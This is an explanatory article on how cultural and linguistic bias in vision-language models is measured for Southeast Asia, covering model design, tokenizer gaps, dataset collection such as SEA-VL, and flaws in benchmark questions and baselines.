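# Cultural and linguistic bias in vision-language models for Southeast Asia, and how it is measured

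## What vision-language models do and why Southeast Asia is a hard test

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes images and text together and, in its most common form, answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a market stall, ask what the woman behind the counter is selling, and get back a word or a few sentences. The quality of the answer depends on what the photograph shows and on the language of the question. Models have done worse on much of Southeast Asian food, ritual, dress, architecture and writing than on things that are better documented on the web, and asking in Khmer or Lao can lower their scores further. Researchers discuss these shortfalls as cultural and linguistic bias. They are difficult to measure because a wrong answer can have several different causes.

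### From picture to answer

Most current VLMs connect an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each one, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. A connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the picture and the question as one sequence and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Manea and Libovický (2025) reviewed 33 multilingual models in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* and found a steady move towards this design since 2020, away from systems that could only classify or match.

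Both parts learn mostly from the web. The language model learns by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. The image encoder learns from pictures and the text that accompanies them, and the best-known recipe is CLIP, a 2021 system with one encoder for images, another for text, and 400 million image-text pairs to learn from. Training takes a batch of pairs, compares each image with every caption in the batch, and adjusts both encoders so that the true caption comes out as the closest match. If v is the vector of an image and s_j the vector of caption j, all of length one, the probability of caption k is

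p(k) = exp(v·s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(v·s_j / τ)

Here v·s is the similarity of the two vectors, and the temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. *SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (Habibi, Firdaus and colleagues, 2026) uses τ = 0.07, which makes a caption about four times as probable as a rival whose similarity is 0.1 lower. The training rewards only the distinctions that captions make. If web captions label two regional soups "Asian noodle soup", nothing in the training pushes their vectors apart.

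An encoder pair like this, used on its own, is an embedding model. It can rank captions for a picture or pictures for a caption, but it cannot write an answer. SEA-CLIP-Tiny is a regional example with 46 million parameters. To test it on question answering, Habibi and colleagues joined the question to each candidate answer and chose the string most similar to the image, a much cruder operation than a VLM performs on the same item. Image generators are a third kind of model. In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) adapted one system of each kind to Southeast Asia and had to treat them as three different architectures.

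A VLM's language model also affects how it handles images. *See It from My Perspective* (2024), an early study of Western bias in VLMs, found that using a language model pre-trained on large amounts of Chinese text reduced that bias. Adding a smaller multilingual dataset only when joining the image and text parts did not substitute for this pre-training. Data coverage, meaning how much material the training data holds about a place, practice or language, therefore has to be considered for both images and text.

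### Eleven countries, several scripts

Southeast Asia comprises Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. The region has about 700 million people and, according to *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025), over 1,300 languages. Even a short list of the larger languages spans four language families and five scripts. The table follows the classification that *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives for the 12 languages in its text-only benchmark.

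| Family | Languages in Latin script | Languages in other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Austronesian | Indonesian, Malay, Filipino, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Sundanese | |
| Austroasiatic | Vietnamese | Khmer |
| Tai-Kadai | | Thai, Lao |
| Sino-Tibetan | | Burmese |

Scripts matter because a model's token vocabulary is fixed before training, and some scripts get very little of it. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5's tokenizer needed almost seven times as many tokens for Lao as for English, while Gemini 3 Pro's needed 2.3 times as many. The vocabulary of SEA-CLIP-Tiny has 51 entries in Thai script and none in Lao, Khmer or Myanmar script, so it represents text in those three scripts as byte fragments. Habibi and colleagues report a truncation rate of 95% for Burmese captions, which lost their endings when they ran past the model's length limit.

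How far scores fall in low-resource languages depends heavily on the model. On text-only school mathematics, Han and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2% in English and 96.4% across eight low-resource languages, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, fell from 93.2% to 36.2%. This difference matters because many published image results for the region come from models closer to Qwen2.5-7B. The two models that Han and colleagues compared language by language scored lowest in Burmese, Khmer and Lao on question answering and summarisation.

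Southeast Asian cultures also cross national borders. Indonesia and Malaysia both have batik, a wax-resist dyed cloth, so "Which country is this from?" may have two defensible answers. For this reason, *Rice-VL* (Pranav, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering all 11 countries in the region, gives country identification less weight in its score. Cultural differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. The Philippines has over 180 ethnolinguistic groups (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026, *Tanawpamana*), and its churches, forts and bridges carry traces of Spanish, American and Japanese presence.

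### Test forms, and what guessing earns

The usual test is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model receives an image and a question about it. In multiple-choice VQA, the model picks from a short list of answers, and the wrong options are called distractors. Scoring is simple, but a model can get some answers right by guessing. The accuracy expected from random guessing, called the chance level, is 25% with four options and 50% for a true/false item.

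When one option is correct more often than the others, a model can score higher without knowing the answers, so the floor rises. De Leon and colleagues tested seven models on 4,046 four-option questions about Philippine heritage sites. Their location questions always offer Metro Manila, Luzon, Visayas and Mindanao. Luzon is correct for 173 of the 499 sites, so a model that always answered "Luzon" would score 34.7%, which they take as the floor for those questions. On a different task, which asks what site holds a given official heritage status, the weakest model scored 34.3%. The floor for that task is 25%, so the score reflects at least some knowledge, whereas the same score on the location questions would reflect none.

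In open-ended VQA, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. Guessing earns almost nothing, but answers are harder to score because a correct one can take many forms. In captioning, the model describes the whole picture. Automatic scores usually count the words or characters a caption shares with a reference text, and Manea and Libovický warn that such scores run on different scales in different languages. A lower score in Thai than in English may therefore be weak evidence that the model's Thai captions are worse.

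In visual grounding, a model marks where a named object is in a picture, normally with a rectangle. *From Local Concepts to Universals* (2024) introduced a cultural version of this task because existing grounding datasets mostly featured generic objects. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. If the true rectangle around a headdress is 100 by 100 pixels and the model draws one of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right, the two share 5,000 square pixels, half of the true rectangle, and together cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. The best of six models that Pranav and colleagues tested averaged 0.317 on Cambodian images. An average like that can come from many imprecise rectangles or from a mixture of good ones and complete misses.

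### Three things called bias

The word "bias" in this literature covers at least three different findings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One form of bias is lower accuracy on regional content. *CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on concepts from 188 countries and regions and found that they did better on Western concepts than on African and Asian ones. Defined strictly, this bias is a cultural gap, meaning the difference in score between Southeast Asian content and comparison content when the language and form of the question stay the same.

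Models also tend to favour better-known places. Two models could each get the origin of 40 out of 100 Lao dishes wrong, one spreading its errors over a dozen countries and the other answering "Thailand" all 40 times. Their accuracy would be identical, and only a tally of the wrong answers would show the difference. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tallied the wrong answers of ten models on generated images of 247 dishes from 30 countries. The models often assigned misplaced African and Asian dishes to India or China, and tended to assign misplaced European and North American dishes to the United States. Adding a street or landmark behind the food also affected the answers, cutting country accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

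The term "Western bias" is therefore too narrow, at least in Asia. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), which tests models on images containing misleading flags and landmarks, GPT-5's errors also leaned towards India, China and Japan when they did not follow the planted cue. But its performance held up better on Southeast Asian items than on items from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, possibly because of recent data collection in Southeast Asia. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) reports that the performance gap between well-documented and poorly documented places widens when the question asks which region a thing belongs to, perhaps because a model that knows little about the thing's origin guesses a familiar region.

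Stereotyped statements about people are a separate problem. *VIGNETTE* (2025) collected model outputs that described Chinese people as bad at chess and Greeks as unable to grill. A model could correctly identify every dish in Luang Prabang and still produce similar stereotypes about Laotians. There is little evidence on how models stereotype Southeast Asians. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, tested associations between faces and countries for six racial groups, none of them Southeast Asian. Manea and Libovický note that attempts to make a model more culturally aware can add to the problem if they teach it to portray a region only through traditional imagery.

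The published regional benchmarks mostly measure accuracy. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) describes all existing cultural VLM benchmarks as tests of recognising objects, places, practices and artifacts. Several regional benchmarks also lack the comparison with other regions needed to show a cultural gap. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, scored 0.82 on Pranav and colleagues' open and closed questions about Thailand and 0.40 on those about Timor-Leste. These scores show a large spread within the region, but not how the model would have done on equally hard questions about France.

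### One wrong answer, four possible causes

In a hypothetical case, a student in Vientiane photographs a bowl of khao poon, a Lao soup of rice noodles in spiced coconut broth, and asks in Lao what it is. The model answers "laksa", a better-known noodle soup from Malaysia and Singapore. The error looks like the pull towards familiar places, but identifying that pattern doesn't explain why the model made the error.

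The model may have misread the question. Most training data contains little Lao, and even text-only testing came late. Gao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) present *LaoBench* as the first large-scale benchmark for the language. Models can also confuse a language with a larger related one. In some failed attempts at Ilocano mathematics problems, Han and colleagues found that models had read *lawas*, "week", as the Cebuano word for "body", and they suspect that Thai and Lao carry the same risk. Asking about the same photograph in English can help show whether language is the problem. A difference between the Lao and English scores, over many such pairs, is a language gap. The gap may also arise because the model understands the question but has learned the dish's name in Latin letters and not in Lao script.

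The model may instead handle the language but fail at recognition, because its image encoder represents the bowl as similar to laksa. Pranav and colleagues saw something similar with kaya toast, a Singaporean and Malaysian breakfast of toast with coconut jam. It looks like Western bread, and models gave generic predictions for it. If a model can describe khao poon correctly once someone supplies the name, it has learned about the dish but did not recognize it in the picture.

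If it cannot, it lacks the fact, which can happen even when its recognition is good. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test on Chinese regional cuisines, models scored up to 97% on standard multiple-choice tasks, but the eight models asked to choose which of four cuisines a pictured dish came from scored only 38–56%. Recognition and knowledge are harder to separate in a question like the student's, because a name is itself a fact. A model that has never learned the words "khao poon" cannot produce them, even if it can easily tell the soup from laksa.

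The last possibility is that the question is badly made. If this were a benchmark item, the answer key might accept one romanised spelling of khao poon and reject another, or the photograph might be cropped so tightly that a Lao cook would hesitate. Translation adds other faults, and about two-thirds of the 23 multilingual benchmarks in Manea and Libovický's survey rely on it. *Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) argues that tests derived from English carry Western assumptions even when the translation is accurate. Giving the item to Lao speakers would expose many of these faults, but not every benchmark includes that step, and Tanawpamana, for example, has no human baseline.

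These causes can also occur together, and a single wrong answer is not enough to tell them apart. That requires sets of questions that change one thing at a time.

### Where the errors land

The argument that these systems cause harm relies more on where people use them than on documented cases. Habibi and colleagues list education, shopping search, digital archives and assistive technology among the uses of image-text models, and note that people who have to rely on a translation system can lose culturally specific meaning. Blind and partially sighted people use image descriptions and cannot easily tell when one is wrong. Travellers are also at risk because people increasingly use AI to learn about places and heritage, as De Leon and colleagues observe. The most serious risk is that a model mistakes an emergency for a celebration, which sometimes happened when *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*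 (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures of fire. The models also identified prominent Western festivals but gave vague labels to less familiar celebrations.

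## Deciding what counts as culture and collecting the images

Benchmark makers have to decide what counts as Southeast Asian culture and find pictures of it before they can write questions. That decision limits what any score can mean. A model that gets 90% on a benchmark of temples and noodle dishes may fail questions about funerals, school uniforms or bus stations. Benchmark makers usually start from a list of categories, an official heritage register, or whatever local people choose to send in, and many combine these.

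### Category lists, registers and open calls

A category list is the easiest way to get variety. CVQA, a multilingual visual question-answering (VQA) benchmark from 2024, has categories such as cuisine, landmarks, traditions and art, daily life, transport, and plants and animals. Such categories keep food from dominating a collection, but they often have little theory of culture behind them. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, trace CVQA's ten categories to OK-VQA, a general question-answering benchmark unrelated to culture. Another cultural benchmark they discuss uses only five. They also mapped the roughly 100 categories used in the 35 papers they reviewed onto a common list of concepts, and found that food and visual arts were far better covered than utensils or celebrations.

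Category labels can also be too vague to show what a collection contains. *VietMEAgent* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) collected 28,484 images of Vietnamese culture in twelve categories. In the published breakdown, cuisine, architecture, clothing and five other named groups each hold between 8% and 11% of the images, and "miscellaneous" holds 43.9%. These shares add up to about 114%, so at least one of them is wrong. If the shares for the eight named groups are right, about 30% of the images fall outside them. Even then, an overall score on this set would depend heavily on images whose subjects the breakdown doesn't identify.

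Benchmark builders can use a heritage register, in which officials have already selected what counts as culture. SEA-VQA, a 2024 benchmark with 488 images from eight of the region's eleven countries, takes its material from UNESCO's heritage lists. De Leon and colleagues cite the Philippine registry of cultural property for their benchmark of heritage sites. Each register entry has a name, a description and an official body behind it, so the reference answers are easy to defend.

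However, a practice gets onto a register only after somebody has prepared a nomination. People all over Myanmar put thanakha, a paste of ground aromatic wood, on their faces and bodies, and most households own a stone for grinding it. UNESCO added it to its lists only on 2 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *Myanmar's Thanakha culture inscribed on UNESCO intangible cultural heritage list* (2026), so a benchmark maker who copied the register in November would have missed it. The lists are also short, with 903 elements from 161 countries, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO meeting in China adds 60 elements to intangible cultural heritage lists* (2026). Cambodia has eight, according to Xinhua's *Cambodia's traditional wedding inscribed on UNESCO's intangible cultural heritage list* (2026).

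Registers can also favour the formal version of a practice. UNESCO listed chud thai, the Thai national costume, on the same day as thanakha. *Thailand hails UNESCO listing of traditional "Chud Thai" attire* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) describes eight formal styles for women and three for men. *A royal look for the perfect shot at Thailand's Buddhist temples* (AsiaOne, 2026) dates the costume's modernisation to the 1960s, when Queen Sirikit wanted to showcase Thailand's national identity. A model could identify all eleven styles and still misidentify the clothes a rice farmer wears.

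Open calls bring in items that a ministry would be unlikely to nominate, such as instant noodle packets, rambutan-flavoured sweets and hand-painted shop signs. But what they collect depends on who hears about the call, where those people live and what they think is worth photographing. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) analysed 320 papers that present cultural datasets and found that few relied on a single method. Dataset makers used social-science research less often than other sources, and the researchers suspect that favouring convenience and scale reduces depth.

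### SEA-VL: asking people for their own photographs

In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya and colleagues present the SEA-VL dataset, for which they tried and compared three ways of getting images. The dataset comes from SEACrowd, a research community that had already built a shared data hub for the region's languages. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier hub had more than 400 Southeast Asian contributors.

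For the first method, contributors submitted photographs they owned. They stated where they had taken each picture and which of the 11 countries it was relevant to, wrote a caption in English and in their native language, and blurred faces and number plates. At least two validators checked every image, and another joined if their agreement fell below 80%.

The validators rated cultural relevance on five levels. In the guidelines, the top level is for things unique to Southeast Asia, such as pad thai, batik and the Petronas Towers. The middle level is for things from elsewhere that have become common in the region, such as Chinese New Year in Singapore or Eid al-Fitr in Malaysia. The Super Bowl is an example of the bottom level. An image needed an average rating of at least 3 out of 5 to count as relevant, so a good deal of borrowed and mixed culture qualified.

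Validators had to pass a screening test, but they did not have to come from the country in the picture. Under the guidelines, they were to look up anything unfamiliar on Google, Wikipedia or another trustworthy source. Relying on these sources is a weakness, because the practices for which a regional dataset is most needed are often the least documented online.

The campaign ran for 85 days and brought in about 10,000 images, of which 8,018 passed. The table breaks these down by country. An image can count for more than one country. The images per million people are calculated from Cahyawijaya and colleagues' population figures.

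| Country | Accepted images | Images per million people | Mean relevance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 3,242 | 11.5 | 4.54 |
| Singapore | 1,542 | 257 | 4.07 |
| Thailand | 1,006 | 15.2 | 4.41 |
| Myanmar | 586 | 10.5 | 4.41 |
| Philippines | 543 | 4.8 | 4.21 |
| Vietnam | 541 | 5.4 | 4.32 |
| Malaysia | 453 | 13.1 | 4.38 |
| Cambodia | 208 | 11.8 | 4.54 |
| Laos | 157 | 19.6 | 4.32 |
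| Brunei | 72 | 144 | 4.26 |
| Timor-Leste | 12 | 8.6 | 4.22 |

Indonesia and Singapore together have 57% of the country labels. Indonesia's share, about 39%, is roughly in line with its share of the region's population, about 41%. Singapore has 18% of the labels but under 1% of the people. Vietnam and the Philippines have the fewest labels relative to their populations.

The organisers had tried to prevent this by giving contributors points towards co-authorship, two for an image from Indonesia, Singapore or the Philippines and four for one from Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar or Timor-Leste. The threshold was 200 points, so a contributor needed 50 photographs from Laos or 100 from Indonesia. The incentive did not make up for publicising the project through social media, mailing lists and the authors' own networks. Almost 46% of the authors come from Indonesia. Cahyawijaya and colleagues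 think it would be better to have a representative in each country who could travel outside the cities, but this would cost a lot more.

### Filtering the web by resemblance

The second method searches existing collections of web images for pictures that look Southeast Asian. A filter compares the image-encoder vector of each candidate with the vectors of a set of reference images that people have already accepted as culturally relevant. The filter keeps image x if

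(1/|R|) Σ_{z∈R} cos(λ(x), λ(z)) ≥ ρ

Here R is the reference set, |R| is the number of images in it, λ(x) is the vector of image x, and cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The candidate's average similarity to all the reference images has to reach the threshold ρ, which is 0.545.

Averaging a candidate's scores across all the reference images favours pictures with a general regional look over close matches to one unusual practice. With 100 references, for example, the filter would reject a candidate that scores 0.9 against one and 0.5 against the other 99, for an average of 0.504, but accept one that scores 0.55 against all of them. This also makes the choice of references important. Cahyawijaya and colleagues used SEA-VQA and the Southeast Asian part of CVQA, and by their own count neither covers Myanmar, Brunei or Timor-Leste.

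They set the threshold by hand. They first discarded everything below 0.515, which removed about 99% of the images. They then sorted the rest into five bands of similarity and had annotators judge the relevance of 50 images from each band in each of three web datasets. The top two bands, 0.545 and above, were about 85% relevant. In CC3M, a collection of 3 million captioned web images, those two bands contained only 3,590 images.

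The 85% figure covers only the images the filter kept, but the same data allow an estimate of how many relevant images it discarded. In CC3M, the three bands just below the threshold held 3,841, 6,824 and 11,885 images, of which 78%, 70% and 58% were relevant. The filter therefore discarded about 14,700 relevant images from these bands and kept about 3,100. These estimates are rough because the percentages come from samples of 50, but the loss is clearly large. It may not matter much for a training set, where it is easy to collect more images, but a benchmark meant to represent a region would be drawn from a pool that excludes most of the relevant ones.

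Cahyawijaya and colleagues then ran the filter on two far larger collections, LAION and COYO, which together contain about 1.28 billion downloadable images. About 1.72 million images passed.

### Removing duplicates

Web collections contain many copies of the same picture, and pictures of a popular landmark can crowd out everything else. To reduce this repetition, a program compares images in pairs and treats two as duplicates when their similarity reaches a threshold ε. Cahyawijaya and colleagues tried four similarity measures and had annotators check the 50 most similar pairs under each. They asked the annotators to judge loosely, by whether keeping both pictures would be redundant for training.

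Perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a 64-bit code and counts the bits that differ, was right for only 2% of its pairs. Encoders did better, ranging from 33% for CLIP to 59% for SigLIP, a larger model. But SigLIP handled about 4 images a second, so the team chose Nomic Embed Vision, which was right 49% of the time and handled about 22 images a second.

This step cut the 1.72 million images to about 1.27 million. (The paper also gives a figure of about 495,000 filtered web images, without explaining the difference.) Since around half of the checked pairs were not duplicates, the program probably also removed many distinct images. Cultural images seem especially prone to this error, because an encoder can represent two woven cloths from neighbouring villages almost identically even when the people who wear them consider them different.

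### Generating images, and comparing the methods

The third method was to generate the images with AI models. The team gave four image generators prompts such as "An image of people eating X", where X was a dish from a food dataset. Other prompts named World Heritage Sites or traditions from UNESCO's lists. Annotators scored the results from 1 (irrelevant to the prompt) to 3 (correct). Stable Diffusion 3.5 did best, scoring 1.42 for food and 1.38 for traditions, but no model reached 1.5 in any category. Real photographs scored close to 3.

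| Method | Time | Images | Relevance or correctness | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors' photographs | 85 days | 8,018 accepted | about 89% relevant | two or more validators per image, five-point scale |
| Filtered web images | 4 days | about 1.27 million | about 85% relevant | three to five annotators, yes/no/not sure, on samples |
| Generated images | not given | none released | below 1.5 out of 3 | one annotator per subject area |

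The 89% and 85% look like a close contest, but they come from different scales and different judges, so the four-point difference means little. The difference in size and speed is much clearer. Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend filtered web images for large training sets and contributors' photographs for difficult tests, which seems right, since a test needs dependable images more than it needs a million of them. (They also tested automatic captioning, where the language of the caption matters as much as the picture.)

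They advise against using generated images at all. All four generators date from early 2025 or before, so one from late 2026 might score differently. Even a better generator would still be a problem for benchmarks, because if it draws a Lao dish wrongly, a VLM that fails to recognise the dish is marked wrong for an error in the image.

### When a country stands in for a culture

SEA-VL labels its photographs by country, as do most datasets in this field. Country labels are easy to collect and compare, but they also shape a dataset in ways that have little to do with culture. For example, Liu and colleagues tested models on 188 countries and regions using a dataset whose concepts were collected country by country, so continents with more countries ended up with more data.

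AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 cultural benchmarks, all text-based, and marked six as treating national borders as cultural ones. One of the six, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Such schemes tend to hide minorities. The Hmong, for example, live in Vietnam, Laos and Thailand, with a large diaspora in the United States. Labelling a photograph of Hmong embroidery "Laos" correctly records where it was taken, but omits the people who made the embroidery and suggests a contrast with Vietnam that may not exist. If a benchmark has only a few such pictures, a model can fail on all of them and still score well for the country.

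SEA-VL avoids part of this problem. Its form has separate questions for where the picture was taken and which country it is relevant to, so a Khmer wedding in California could in principle qualify. Contributors and validators could also give an image several countries, but they seldom did. The 8,018 images have 8,362 country labels in total, so at least 95% of the images have only one.

Batik is hard to label by country. Pranav and colleagues list it under both Indonesia and Malaysia, and even for Indonesian batik, the country is too coarse a label. *Class-Grounded Batik Captioning under Scarce Text Annotation* (2026) uses cloth classified by region, including a pattern of bees and honeycomb from Malang, a city in East Java. A classifier predicts the region and a caption model then includes it in the description, so a wrong prediction produces a fluent caption that gives the wrong origin.

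Sometimes the ownership itself is in dispute. *From ancient legend to global stage* (The Star, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Cambodian minister declared the sbai, a cloth draped across the chest and over one shoulder, to be living cultural heritage. Thai formal dress has a similar cloth, the sabai. Two months earlier, a writer using the name snowblack (2026) had accused Cambodia of rebranding Thai dress as Khmer, in a partisan article for the Thai magazine Praew. The article shows that the "correct" country for a photograph could depend on the nationality of whoever writes the answer key, though it isn't evidence of where the garment comes from.

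A UNESCO listing does not resolve such cases either, since it does not give one country exclusive ownership of a practice. Of the 60 elements added in December 2026, 18 were joint nominations by several countries, according to Xinhua. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer alongside local, diasporic and cross-border groups. They also want datasets to record disagreement and allow more than one correct answer. For a picture of batik, a dataset could accept either country as correct and test knowledge of the technique instead.

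### Whether naming things is enough

Yadav and colleagues object, more basically, that cultural evaluations mostly test whether models can name things, and that this is the shallowest part of culture. They want benchmark makers to use concepts from the study of visual culture, which has long examined how pictures convey meaning. One example is a CVQA photograph of a Philippine rice cake. CVQA's questions cover the cake's name and when people usually sell it. Researchers of material culture would also ask whether the cake has religious significance, who usually makes or eats it, and whether it comes from a home kitchen, a street stall or a factory. CVQA covers two of the seven kinds of question that Yadav and colleagues list for this picture.

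Yadav and colleagues also draw on the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who separated three levels of reading an image. At the first level, a viewer describes what is visible, for example a person holding scissors near a couple's hair. At the second, the viewer recognises this as the symbolic hair cutting of a Khmer wedding. At the third, the viewer understands what the act means to the people taking part. Xinhua lists the hair cutting among the rituals that wish the couple health, prosperity, happiness and children. To test for the deeper levels, Yadav and colleagues would, for instance, ask a model to choose between a literal caption and a symbolic one. They would also have members of the culture define and judge the answers, and check whether models notice that meanings change over time.

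One argument for naming questions is that a model has to recognise a ritual before it can interpret it, as in Panofsky's levels. A model that mistakes the hair cutting at a Cambodian wedding for a visit to the hairdresser cannot understand it as a blessing. Naming questions also have answers that a benchmark maker can check, whereas Cambodians may disagree about what a ritual means. A correct name is a convenient sign that the model has recognised the ritual, but it isn't necessary for understanding, since a child at the wedding may understand the ritual without knowing its formal name.

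Both sides can therefore be right, because a low score on fair naming questions is good evidence that a model does not understand the pictures, but a high score does not settle whether it does. Models that name things well may also do well on meaning. This is still unknown, since Yadav and colleagues set out a research programme and ran no experiments.

### Checks for any dataset

A reader can judge much of this from a few facts about a dataset, starting with who took the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues collected theirs from tourism portals, museums, heritage repositories and educational sites, which tend to show things well lit and at their best. Contributors' own photographs are closer to what a user would upload, but they tend to over-represent cities and well-connected countries. If pictures come from the open web, the model being tested may already have been trained on them.

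Datasets also differ in who judged whether images were culturally relevant. Nguyen and colleagues used experts in Vietnamese anthropology, history and cultural studies, who agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This shows that the experts applied the same standard, though people outside universities might apply a different one. Most of SEA-VL's validators were Indonesian, so Indonesians will often have judged pictures from other countries. When annotators are described only as "native", readers can't tell which country they came from or what happened when they disagreed.

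The number of images per country determines how far a national score can be trusted. If a model answers one question per image and gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scored 50% on questions about SEA-VL's images, with one question per image, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for Indonesia (3,242 images), about 7 for Cambodia (208) and about 28 for Timor-Leste (12). Someone guessing at random on 12 four-option questions would get at least half right about one time in 18. Keeping the margin within 5 points requires about 385 images, and SEA-VL has at least that many for seven of the eleven countries.

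## Writing the questions and choosing the wrong answers

A question can test very little even when its photograph is well chosen. *Seeing Culture* (Satar, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from an earlier benchmark. The question asks what a picture most likely shows, "considering the cultural significance of dance in Cambodia", and offers a religious ceremony, a traditional folk dance, a modern interpretative dance and a historical narrative. The wording reveals the country and the subject, so a model can narrow down the options without using the picture.

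The options can also give the answer away. If a question asks for a Vietnamese gong and only one of four photographs shows a musical instrument, a model needs no knowledge of Vietnam to get it right. In other cases, common knowledge is enough. *SEA-VQA* (Urailertprasert, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about the main purpose of a Vietnamese festival. The options are showcasing individual talents, celebrating a historical event, promoting local businesses and initiating young people into adulthood, and someone who has never been to Vietnam could make a good guess from festivals elsewhere. Another question, on a picture from Laos, asks what several stages of craft work in one place suggest about the scale of production, which could be asked about a workshop anywhere.

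Some clues that let a model answer without looking at the picture are easy to remove. *BLEnD-Vis* turned text questions into image questions by replacing the item's name with a placeholder such as "this food", so that the model has to identify it from the picture. Other clues are found only when someone tests the questions.

### Removing the picture, shuffling the options, asking people

The most direct way to check whether a question needs its image is to ask it again without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces this idea to work from 2017, which found that models trained on an early VQA dataset often answered correctly from the question alone. The problem persists in *HumanVQA* (2026), a general benchmark with no cultural focus, where GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without them. Across the models tested, accuracy was 57–94% with images and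 49–60% without. A model that scored close to 57% with images may have got almost nothing from them.

An image-free score has to be compared with the chance level. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that models can answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without any image, but guessing would earn 25% on a four-option test. The paper also sorts these correct answers by cause. Some were lucky guesses, and others came from poorly framed questions. For example, asking what is unusual about the colour of a rose nudges the model towards an uncommon colour such as black. In a cultural benchmark, a high image-free score can also mean that the questions name the practice and the model knows the culture. Such questions test cultural knowledge, but not whether the model can recognise the practice in an image.

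Shuffling the options so that the correct answers fall evenly across the four positions limits a model that always answers "A" to a score of 25%. In a stricter version, the model answers each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and gets credit only if it is right every time. Random guessing then scores about 0.4%.

Neither check tests whether the answer key is right, as a human baseline is meant to do. Ideally, people from the culture would answer nearly every question correctly, and people from elsewhere would do little better than chance. The *Cultural Moment Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on videos of 306 Southeast Asian concepts, had 14 people answer its questions. Even the expert raters scored below chance on concepts from a neighbouring country. This suggests the questions need country-specific knowledge, and perhaps that knowing a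 similar custom at home leads people to the wrong option. However, 14 raters is a small sample for seven countries.

### SEA-VQA: a model drafts and people edit

SEA-VQA has 1,999 four-option questions in English. They cover 53 heritage items, which the paper calls cultures, from Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. The paper counts 515 images, although other descriptions of the dataset give 488. Indonesia has 752 of the questions. Singapore has 32, all on a single heritage item.

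Urailertprasert and colleagues took the images from UNESCO's heritage collection and gave each one to GPT-4 with a description, the name of the culture and the country. They asked for 20 challenging questions that required several steps of reasoning and did not explicitly mention the culture. Each question needed one correct answer and three nearly correct ones. The team had tried batches of 1 to 30 questions and found that 20 gave variety without straying from the topic.

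Graduate students from Southeast Asia who specialised in computer vision and language processing then removed questions that were nonsensical, unanswerable or wrong. They could use a search engine when unsure. Drafting cost less than $15 in total, or about $0.008 per question, compared with more than $0.28 per question on a local labelling platform.

GPT-4 Turbo scored from 33.6% on Indonesia to 68.8% on Singapore, and Gemini Pro Vision from 17.6% on Vietnam to 45.3% on Indonesia. The paper gives overall averages of 36.5% and 27.5%, but its country scores and question counts imply about 43% and 34%. The difference may come from how the questions were weighted. The two models scored 82.2% and 76.0% on A-OKVQA, a general test of common sense and world knowledge.

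The large drop from A-OKVQA can't be attributed to culture alone, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. GPT-4 had drafted these questions and marked the correct answers, yet GPT-4 Turbo got more than half of them wrong. One likely reason is that the drafting model could read the description and the tested model could not. For example, one question, which even a gong player might find hard, was about the typical range of diameters of the Vietnamese gongs in a picture. The correct answer is 25 to 80 centimetres, and GPT-4 chose 15 to 35.

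Other errors look more like failures to understand a culture. When shown a *canang*, an instrument used in Mak Yong theatre, both models placed it in *wayang kulit*, the better-known shadow puppetry. They also did badly on questions that require telling similar traditions apart, such as the Royal Ballet of Cambodia and Thai *khon*, which local people can distinguish by costume and dance patterns.

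The main SEA-VQA results include neither model scores without the images nor a human score. Reviewers checked the answer key, but they were given the country, culture and description, and approving an answer is easier than finding it. These weaknesses still matter because developers of regionally trained models report gains on SEA-VQA.

### Questions written by people

Clear instructions can help question writers avoid some of these faults. For *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), teams of native speakers in eight Asian countries, including Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam, wrote questions in their own languages. Team members had lived in the country for more than ten years. They also listed the minimum facts needed to answer each question. When a model chose the right option, it had to explain why, and a judge model (a language model that scores another model's text) compared the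 explanation with those facts. This check showed that some correct answers rested on shortcuts such as eliminating options.

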